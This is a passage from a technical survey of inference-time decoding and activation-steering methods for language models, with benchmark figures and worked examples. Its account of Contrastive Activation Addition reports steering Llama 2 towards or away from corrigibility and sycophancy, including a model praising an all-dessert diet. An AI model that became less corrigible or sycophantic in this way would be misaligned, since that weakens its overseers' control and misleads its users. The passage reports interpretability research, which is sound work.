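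The speed-up depends on how many draft tokens the software accepts. In SpecBound, each draft token uses at most 10 layers, and a round has at most eight drafts. With a 32-layer model, a full round takes as long as running 102 layers, 80 for drafting and 22 for checking, while generating eight tokens the ordinary way takes 256. If the software accepts all eight drafts, generation is 2.5 times as fast. By Wen and Feng's formula, the speed-up falls to 1.6 times if each draft has a 90% chance of acceptance, and almost disappears at 80%. The formula somewhat underestimates the speed-up, since many drafts stop before layer 10.

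SpecBound produced the same output as the original Vicuna 7B, an old model from 2023, and ran 2.15 times as fast across six kinds of task. The speedup ranged from 1.65 times on multi-turn conversation to 2.94 times on translation. Zhu, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Dynamic Exits for LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose the exit layer and the number of drafts at each step, and reached 2.0 to 2.7 times the normal speed on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

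The most recent of these methods, *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026), reuses the deep hidden vectors from the last checking pass and runs only the final few layers to write new drafts, whereas earlier methods draft from shallow layers. The paper reports average speed-ups of up to 2.7 times on models of about 4 billion parameters, 28% faster than EAGLE-3, a leading drafting method. The text was at least as good as a normally fine-tuned model's.

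Without special training, newer models can skip few of their layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) based the exit rule on how closely each layer's logits match the final ones, which isn't available in a real system. They then looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than 5%.

| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge | Layers skipped, mathematics |
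|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, but they apply only to rules based on similar logits. The models in this test always chose the top token, so a layer with the same top token as the final layer would have been good enough, even if its other logits were far off. Shen and Zou used that looser standard on Llama 3.2 1B with a trained exit layer. They calculated a possible speed-up of 3.3 times for a 6% drop in accuracy, without accounting for the missing keys and values. Together, these results suggest that newer models can still stop early, but not by applying the output projection directly to an intermediate layer's vector.

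### Contrasting an early layer with the last

An early distribution can also serve as something to move away from. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the idea that later layers add factual knowledge. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may find "Seattle" plausible at every depth, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the later layers. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown. With $q_N$ for the final distribution and $q_M$ for that of an earlier layer, a token's new score is

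$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

and the softmax of these scores gives the probabilities for sampling.

Suppose the last layer gives token A a probability of 0.50 and token B 0.40, while the early layer gives A 0.45 and B 0.05. The scores are 0.11 for A and 2.08 for B. If no other token is a candidate, B's probability becomes 0.88, although A is more probable at the last layer.

Ratios of tiny probabilities are unreliable. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 and would beat both A and B. DoLa therefore keeps only tokens with

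$$q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w)$$

and sets the rest to zero. With the usual $\alpha = 0.1$, this plausibility filter is the same cut-off as min-p with $m = 0.1$. In the example, it removes every token below 0.05. It also protects obvious choices, since a token with a probability above 0.91 has no surviving rivals. But a token that rises from 0.005 to 0.06 passes the filter, and its ratio of 12 beats B's 8. Among the surviving tokens, only growth counts.

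At each step, DoLa chooses the candidate early layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It measures the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Chuang and colleagues had noticed that this difference stayed large until late layers for names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but shrank by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the".

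DoLa was tested on the original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. On mathematics problems, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.8 points. Generation took 1–8% longer.

These gains have mostly not carried over to other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models, tuning its settings for each. They also found that the original multiple-choice scores were calculated without the softmax, and that leaving it out can favour answers because of their length. With the softmax restored, DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's score on one measure from 0.41 to 0.52, compared with the 0.64 reported in the original paper. The table shows how often each model ranked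 the true answer first.

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

Da Silva and colleagues suggest this is because, in the models they examined, the probabilities of true and false answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so an early layer did not help distinguish them. The logit lens's bias towards certain tokens at each layer may add to the problem, because dividing by $q_M$ penalises those tokens in every context.

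*PruneCD* (2025) found that although DoLa can choose among several layers, it nearly always picked the lowest of them in Llama 3.1 8B. PruneCD instead contrasts the model with a copy of itself that lacks some layers, and raised a Mistral model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 51.6% to 54.1%. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's contrast between layers but uses attention to choose the layer.

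*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 errors that models made with high confidence and 200 confident correct answers. The most successful setting it lists for Mistral 7B used layer 20 and corrected 22 errors, but it also made 16 correct answers wrong. No version brought a meaningful gain while preserving at least 97% of correct answers, a threshold set in advance. None of these tests covers a model released in 2026, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect DoLa to make a newer model more truthful.

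### Variety without a higher temperature

A higher temperature makes repeated answers to a prompt more varied, but it can't change which tokens the model ranks highest, and each answer is still sampled independently. Changing the hidden vectors can alter the ranking and make the answers depend on one another. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) presents STARS, a method that generates several answers at once and pushes their hidden vectors apart at every token.

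Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the current vectors of $N$ answers at a chosen layer, and let them be the columns of a matrix $H$. The software adds a vector $v_i$ to each $h_i$, and these added vectors form the columns of $V$. It looks for

$$\max_V \; \log\det\left((H+V)^\top(H+V)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\top V = \alpha I$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the new vectors span. If two answers have the same vector $(2, 0, 0)$, that shape has an area of zero. Adding $(0, 1, 0)$ to one and $(0, 0, 1)$ to the other gives an area of 3. The constraint makes the added vectors perpendicular to each other and equally long, so every answer gets its own direction. The matrices that satisfy it form a Stiefel manifold.

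Solving this fully at every token would take too long, so the software starts with random directions perpendicular to all the current vectors and improves them in one step, using a formula to set the step's length. In tests, the result came within about 2% of the full solution in about 3% of the time. None of these directions represents a concept chosen in advance.

Each added vector has squared length $\alpha$, which is a constant $C$ times the square of the largest singular value of $H$. For 20 answers with nearly identical vectors, each added vector is about 1.4 times as long as the vector it changes when $C = 0.1$, and about 3.2 times as long when $C = 0.5$.

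### Results on writing software tests

In TESTEVAL, a model writes tests for short programs. The main measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run in at least one of 20 generated tests. The table compares ordinary sampling with STARS at $C = 0.5$.

| Temperature | Gemma 1.1 2B, sampling | Gemma 1.1 2B, STARS | Qwen3 1.7B, sampling | Qwen3 1.7B, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 39.0% | 4.7% | 91.4% |
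| 0.4 | 2.3% | 40.0% | 13.6% | 91.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 34.1% | 23.9% | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 33.0% | 37.1% | 92.2% |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 34.8% | 60.0% | 91.1% |

With STARS, coverage hardly depends on the temperature. Under ordinary sampling, Gemma's coverage peaked at 12.5% at temperature 1.8, so raising the temperature further doesn't close the gap with STARS.

Variety explains only part of this. Most of the tests Qwen wrote with ordinary sampling did not run. At temperature 1, STARS raised the share that ran from 12% to 42%, and coverage with only one test per program was 82%, compared with 57% for sampling. Using all 20 tests instead of one added 9 points of coverage with STARS and 3 with sampling. Adding random vectors also helped Qwen, raising coverage at temperature 0.2 from 4.7% to 58%. On Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect, and STARS lowered the share of tests with valid syntax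 from 90–96% to about 79%.

A second benchmark, in which models propose scientific ideas, measures variety more directly. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 3B with three random seeds and had GPT-4.1 mini score the ideas out of 10. At temperature 0.2, STARS with $C = 0.5$ raised the score for the number and variety of ideas from 2.6 to 5.1. But on this task, raising the temperature achieves most of what STARS does. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 scored 5.3, and adding STARS raised that only to 5.8 while lowering the originality score from 6.0 to 5.8.

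The limits of temperature are clearer when the model is asked to roll a die. Under ordinary sampling, it gave "2" and "3" a combined probability of 86%, "1" about 0.006% and "6" about 0.0001%. Doubling the temperature would raise "1" to only 0.4% and "6" to 0.05%. STARS at $C = 7$ raised them to 36% and 3%. These are averages over 200 rolls, so the distribution for a single roll may still have been lopsided.

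### Where to insert the vectors

Zhu and colleagues normally add the vectors to the outputs of the attention heads, before the matrix that projects those outputs into the residual stream. They compared this with adding the vectors to the residual stream after the layer's feed-forward block. The figures are for Gemma at temperature 0.6.

| Place and strength | Valid syntax | Tests that run | Line coverage |
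|---|---|---|---|
| No added vectors | 93.5% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention, $C = 0.1$ | 89.2% | 1.7% | 12.1% |
| Attention, $C = 0.5$ | 79.2% | 3.9% | 34.1% |
| Residual stream, $C = 0.1$ | 90.7% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Residual stream, $C = 0.5$ | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues prefer to edit attention outputs because these outputs tolerate stronger edits. Each one is only one of many contributions to the residual stream, which probably softens the effect of an edit. But at the lower strength, editing the residual stream did better than either attention setting on syntax and working tests, and nearly matched the best coverage. It may therefore be the better choice for someone who can tune the strength carefully.

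The best layer differed between models, and rankings did not change smoothly from one layer to the next. In Qwen3 1.7B, layer 6 ranked first of 28, while layer 5 ranked twentieth. The experiments only used models with up to about 3 billion parameters, so the method's value for larger ones is unknown.

Changing the weights can also increase variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers of a model trained to follow instructions to their state before that training. Answers became more varied with little change in quality, and the gain in variety persisted at a temperature of 1.5.

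## Adding a steering vector: how to build it and which layer to choose

A steering vector represents a concept, such as politeness or refusal, and pushes every answer towards it. The vectors in the previous section represented no concept and pushed several answers apart. The most common kind of steering vector needs no training. It is the model's average hidden vector over one set of texts minus the average over another set that differs in the concept.

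### The procedure

The first step is to write pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same request. The model reads each text, and the software records the hidden vector after every layer at one position, usually the last. For $N$ pairs, the steering vector at layer $l$ is the average difference

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\big)$$

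where $x_i^+$ is the text with the concept and $x_i^-$ the text without it. While the model generates, the software changes the hidden vector at the chosen layer and positions to

$$h' = h + \alpha v_l$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept.

Averaging removes accidental differences between the texts of a pair. If three pairs give the differences $(1, 0.2)$, $(0.8, -0.4)$ and $(1.2, 0.2)$, the average is $(1, 0)$. The second entry, which depended on the wording of each pair, cancels out.

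A difference that all the pairs share does not cancel. If the wanted answer were "Yes" in every pair, the vector would also contain the general difference between "Yes" and "No", and would push the model toward agreeing with everything. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) used about 700 pairs per task, with "Yes" as the wanted answer in half of them and "No" in the other half.

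Some concepts have no natural opposite, so *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average hidden vector of a sample of ordinary training text.

Methods also differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Some add it once, at the last token of the prompt, so it affects later tokens only through the key-value cache and the tokens the model generates. Others add it at every new token, so it acts directly on the whole answer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extracts vectors at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole text, but adds them at every position.

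### From one pair to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which builds the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The software pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens and subtracts their hidden vectors position by position. It then scales the differences and adds them to the hidden vectors at the matching positions of the user's prompt. With this edit, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult wrote a declaration of love.

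They also built a wedding vector for the largest GPT-2. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Steering had a smaller effect on toxic language. The average toxicity score of OPT 6.7B fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while the perplexity of its text rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

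A vector built from a single pair of prompts includes accidental differences between them. Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that averages over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". The software records the hidden vectors at that letter, averages the differences between the paired vectors, and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. Building a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

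"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. One was corrigibility, a willingness to let people change the model. On 50 new questions, adding the corrigibility vector raised the 13B model's average probability for the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Adding the sycophancy vector to the 13B model slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

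The vectors also affected free text, although they were computed from single letters. When asked about eating only dessert, the 7B model praised the idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

Later work often calls this recipe difference-in-means. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) attributes the method's theoretical grounding to Marks and Tegmark (2023), who showed that the difference between two classes' averages gives a direction that causally affects the output.

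### Vectors from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can supply steering vectors without any contrasting texts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the hidden vectors of one layer from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero. Steering raises one activation before decoding, which adds a multiple of that feature's direction to $\hat{x}$. If $\hat{x}$ then replaces $x$, the model also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

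People usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows why this can go wrong. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it at medium strength did not make the model write "primary", and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just occurred. By contrast, steering with a feature in layer 22 made the model write fluently about hair.

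They measure the difference with two scores. Both begin by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction and taking the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, the software gives the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raises the feature strongly. It then finds the highest-ranked token from the list and computes

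$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank in the new prediction, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the same quantity without the edit.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

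Features with high output scores steered better. Without filtering, generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the steered feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is more independent. It rates each text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, then combines the three ratings. The table gives the averages for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

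| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as first published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the first row. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, and prompting still scored far higher. Each concept also has only one feature per layer, so filtering drops the concepts whose features fail, while the difference-in-means and prompting averages cover all concepts. The output score is still worth computing because it takes one pass per feature and can rule out a direction before anyone generates a long text with it.

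### What changes with depth

A steering vector added at an early layer passes through most of the network. Later layers can adapt it to the context, but they can also overwrite it or amplify parts of it unrelated to the concept. If the vector is added near the end, few layers remain to adapt it, and its effect approaches that of a logit bias.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measured how strongly the logits react to small random changes at each layer. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the reaction per unit of added length fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25, the last. The more the logits reacted to random changes at a layer, the less effect steering tended to have there, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 across five kinds of prompt. This fits the idea that early edits are erratic but doesn't prove it, because hidden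 vectors usually get longer with depth. A change of fixed length then becomes a smaller part of the vector, which alone would shrink the reaction.

Because hidden vectors grow longer in later layers, it is also harder to compare steering across layers. If hidden vectors have length 20 at one layer and 80 at a later one, an added vector of length 10 is half as long as the first and an eighth as long as the second. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer without rescaling each layer's steering vector, and they note that this may have affected which layer worked best.

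They also took the vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and added it at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17 of 32. They attribute the drop to the model having already used the information for further processing by then.

Middle layers, broadly defined, usually work best. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector worked even at the first layer of the 48-layer GPT-2, and that its effect peaked at layer 6 and then declined. Mentioning a topic somewhere in a text may need less precise timing than choosing one answer over another.

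### Steering directions and rows of the output projection

If a steering vector only makes certain tokens more likely, one could build it from the rows of $W_U$ without example texts. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that choose a tool, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing its name.

The steering vector was the difference between two tools' average hidden vectors, each taken at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. It was added once, at the last prompt token. A list of 15 tools gives 210 pairs of a requested tool and a different target. Steering at the last layer made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write the target's full name in 56–78% of these pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

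They then compared this vector with the difference between the rows of $W_U$ for the first tokens of the two tools' names. Both vectors had the same length. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from 100 sampled pairs, and the model's 32 layers are numbered from 0.

| Layer | Steering vector | Difference of $W_U$ rows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 15% | 1% |
| 20 | 26% | 9% |
| 25 | 44% | 73% |
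| 28 | 55% | 73% |
| 30 | 62% | 73% |
| 31 | 53% | 73% |

The steering vector works better than the rows of $W_U$ in the middle layers but worse near the end. The contrast was sharper in Qwen3 4B. At layer 23 of 36, the steering vector switched the tool 46% of the time, compared with 0% for the rows of $W_U$. At the last layer, the rates were 67% for the steering vector and 78% for the rows of $W_U$. Random vectors of the same length never switched the tool.

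In another test, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector that lay along the output directions of all fifteen tools, then rescaled the remainder to the full vector's original length. At the layers where steering had its largest lead, 92–100% of its switches still occurred, but at the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. Vectors built the same way therefore act through what later layers compute when added at middle layers, and by directly favouring certain tokens when added at the last layer.

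In the middle layers, this vector can do something a logit bias can't, but it switches fewer calls there than in later layers. On Llama, it switched 15% of calls at layer 16 and 62% at layer 30. Someone who just wants a particular word next is better off intervening late, and the simplest way to do that is to add a bias to that token's logit.

A bias fails when two tools' names start with the same token, because an edit at the last layer can change only the first token of the name. Four of the tools had names starting with "get". With or without the edit, the model wrote "get" and then completed the name of the tool the user had asked for. Steering at an earlier layer with strength 2 switched the model to the other tool in 24 of 36 trials on Gemma 3 4B, but in only 2 on Llama and none on Qwen3 4B.

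### Testing every layer

The most direct way to choose a layer is to add each layer's vector in turn and measure the result. Panickssery and colleagues did this with strengths of 1 and −1 on 50 questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the 7B model, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13B model. The best layers were similar for all seven behaviours.

For a 32-layer model, such a sweep takes 32 × 2 × 50 = 3,200 runs per behaviour. That is little work when each run produces one letter, but a lot when each produces a page of text that someone has to judge. A sweep requires no theory of how the model represents the concept, so it is the baseline for judging the shortcuts below.

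### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* replaces most of the sweep with the logit lens. At each layer, it measures how often the lens ranks the right answer first on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". It recommends the layer where this happens most often. This takes one pass per prompt and about a thirtieth of the computation of a 32-layer sweep.

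The study tested five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. For each kind, it built a vector from prompts with one particular answer, added it to prompts with other answers, and recorded how much the first answer's probability rose. The rank correlation across layers between lens accuracy and this rise ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. Both quantities grow with depth, but on Gemma 2 2B a correlation of 0.51 remained after the study controlled for depth.

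On that 26-layer model, the recommended layer achieved more than 99% of the best layer's effect for all five kinds of prompt when the final layer was excluded. The much simpler rule of always steering at layer 24 did nearly as well. It achieved at least 99% of the best effect on three kinds of prompt, 92% on arithmetic and 79% on geography, so most of the benefit for this type of task comes from steering late.

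The lens is more useful for deciding whether to steer. The study built 25 simple contrasts, such as Europe against Asia or loud against quiet, and could measure steering on 24 of them. Across five models, a contrast's highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. The study advises against difference-in-means steering when that accuracy is below 0.05 and considers it promising above 0.1.

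Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are near zero. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed around 0.85 on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The contrast between odd and even numbers was an exception. Its lens accuracy reached 0.27 on Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01 because the difference vector did not point towards the target word.

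The study also compared its advice with the usual choice of the middle layer. Adding a vector at layer 22 to replace London with Paris made Gemma 2 2B place Big Ben in the heart of Paris. The same procedure at layer 13, the middle layer, changed nothing. By contrast, steering refusal in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was effective from layer 8 onwards.

### A different layer for each prompt

A sweep finds the layer that works best on average. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, constructed a tiny model in which no single layer suits every prompt. Its hidden vector has two entries, $(a, b)$. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the model sets negative entries to zero. The wanted behaviour has the score

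$$u = 2a + g(b) - 1$$

where $g$ falls from 0 to −3 as $b$ rises from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until $b = 12$, and then rises by 0.75 per unit.

The model has four possible inputs and already shows the wanted behaviour on two of them. Subtracting the average activation on the other two from the average activation on these two gives a steering vector of $(1, -6)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 4)$ at layer 2.

The third input's vector at layer 1 is $(0, -8)$. Steering at layer 1 changes it to $(1, -14)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ at layer 2 and scores 1. Steering at layer 2 instead changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 4)$, which scores −2. The fourth input starts at $(0, 16)$, and layer 2 is the better place to steer it.

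| Input | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fourth | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

A sweep would select layer 2 because its average score is higher, even though steering there gives worse results on two of the four inputs. The example depends on the score first falling and then rising as $b$ increases. Gadgil and colleagues point out that layer 2 would always be the better choice if the score were linear in the logits, but they argue that real behaviours seldom depend on the logits so simply.

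The experiment used 13 sets of 1,000 two-option questions. For each question, it applied steering at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how fast the log-odds of the wanted answer rose with the strength. Choosing the best layer separately for each question increased this slope by 55% on Llama 2 7B and 86% on Qwen1.5 14B, compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one on Llama and 6.5 layers away on Qwen.

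Those gains require knowing in advance which layer will work best for each prompt. The practical version trains a small network to predict that layer from an embedding of the prompt, using training labels from a sweep over layers for every training question. Its gains were smaller. The slope rose 19% on Llama, from 1.26 to 1.50, and 12% on Qwen, from 1.49 to 1.68. The share of questions that steering moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% on Llama and from 83% to 85% on Qwen. The method also improved steering on the 64-layer Qwen3 32B.

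### TopoSteer and the spread of the differences

Another method, LayerNavigator (2025), scores each layer using only the pairs used to build the vector. The score is the sum of two measures. The first is how well the layer separates the two classes of text along the steering direction, and the second is how closely the differences within individual pairs align with that direction.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a nearly opposite criterion in TopoSteer. They rescale each entry of the hidden vectors to a common spread and treat the pairs' differences as points. They then connect all the points with the shortest network of straight lines between them, called a minimum spanning tree, and choose the layer with the longest tree.

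If three pairs have the differences $(2, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, the tree has lines of length 1 and 2, for a total length of 3. Adding the same vector to all three differences leaves the length unchanged, so the steering vector, which is the average difference, has no direct effect on the score. If all three differences were $(2, 1)$, the length would be zero, even though a single vector would then describe every pair exactly, which looks like the ideal case for steering.

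A theorem in the paper shows how the two criteria diverge. Suppose the class averages stay fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor $s$. The tree then becomes $s$ times as long, while LayerNavigator's separation score falls:

$$D(s) = \frac{B}{B + s^2 W}$$

Here $B$ is the variation between the classes and $W$ is the variation within them. If both equal 1, doubling the variation between examples doubles the tree's length and lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.2. The theorem explains why the methods pick different layers, but not why greater spread should make steering work better.

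The evidence comes from experiments on five models and six personality traits, with 100 test questions per trait. The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer when steering at one layer. The last column shows a version of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to the same length.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
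| Llama 3 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

On Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, the choice hardly mattered. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two and three layers at once, for a total of 15 comparisons with LayerNavigator. The standard version of TopoSteer won seven, lost seven and tied one. The equal-length version won ten, lost four and tied one. This fits poorly with the argument behind TopoSteer, which was partly that LayerNavigator misses the length of the differences.

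The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 3B when three layers were steered. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and the probability of the wanted answer was 52%, about chance for a yes-or-no question. The equal-length version selected the network's last three layers, 33 to 35, and reached 85%. Vectors added that late mostly shift the balance between tokens, so a good score on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that they would change the personality expressed in a longer text.

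Testing candidate layers still gives good results for the time it takes. W2S-Multi, a 2026 method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that learns from such tests, averaged 81.3% over the same tasks and took 16 minutes, compared with 78.9% and 8 minutes for standard TopoSteer. The equal-length version averages about 81.5%, so it matches W2S-Multi without steering the model to choose a layer.

### Where the assumptions conflict

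The logit-lens predictor is based on the assumption that a vector works by pointing towards the target token when the output projection is applied. But in the tool-calling study, middle-layer vectors kept working after Wu and colleagues removed the parts that pointed towards the tool names. Low lens accuracy at a layer therefore rules out a direct effect on the answer token, but not an effect through later layers.

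Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The predictor's tests measure the probability of one factual word immediately after the prompt, which favours late layers. The Llama 2 behaviours and refusal depend on information about the whole request, which the model can compute in earlier layers and use in later ones. Tests of factual recall, such as naming a capital city, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a layer to steer a behaviour such as politeness.

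LayerNavigator assumes that steering works better at layers where the classes are well separated. But in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a trained classifier separated the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at early layers had no effect. With 2,304 entries per vector, a classifier can nearly always find some difference. TopoSteer avoids that problem, but there is no clear explanation for why it works when it does.

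All these methods except *Where to Steer* and W2S-Multi also assume that one choice of layers suits every prompt. This simplification is reasonable when prompts are similar, but an average over varied prompts can hide a group that steering pushes in the wrong direction.

### Choosing a layer in a 32-layer model

Suppose someone wants Llama 3.1 8B to write more formal replies to customers. The results in this example are invented, but the steps follow from the evidence above.

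They write 300 pairs of formal and casual replies to the same messages. The model reads all 600 texts once, and the software saves the hidden vector after each of the 32 layers, so building a steering vector for every layer takes no more passes than building one. It is easy to add a vector one layer away from the intended one by mistake, because Turner and colleagues add their vector before a layer, Panickssery and colleagues add theirs after one, and Hugging Face's list of hidden vectors begins with the embedding.

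The logit-lens predictor doesn't apply to formality, because formality has no single answer token. It would be the starting point for changing a one-word fact. On this model, the predictor's accuracy peaked between layers 25 and 31, depending on the kind of prompt.

Next, they run a coarse sweep over layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. At each layer they try two strengths, which make the added vector a tenth or a quarter as long as the average hidden vector there. Scaling the vector this way keeps the comparison between layers fair. With 50 customer messages, the sweep takes 7 × 2 × 50 = 700 replies, instead of 3,200 for all 32 layers. The table gives the share of replies that readers call formal at the better strength for each layer.

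| No steering | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 48% | 60% | 66% | 62% | 52% | 50% |

With 50 messages, each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so layers 12, 16 and 20 are effectively tied. A second round tests layers 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 on 200 new messages, at one strength each. This takes another 1,000 replies and halves the standard error. Suppose layers 14 and 16 now score 68% and 67%, and the others 61% or less.

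If vectors at two layers work equally well, researchers can choose between them by running 50 unrelated prompts with and without each vector and calculating the KL divergence between the next-token distributions. If the divergence is 0.02 for layer 14 and 0.06 for layer 16, layer 14 is the better choice because its vector changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts less.

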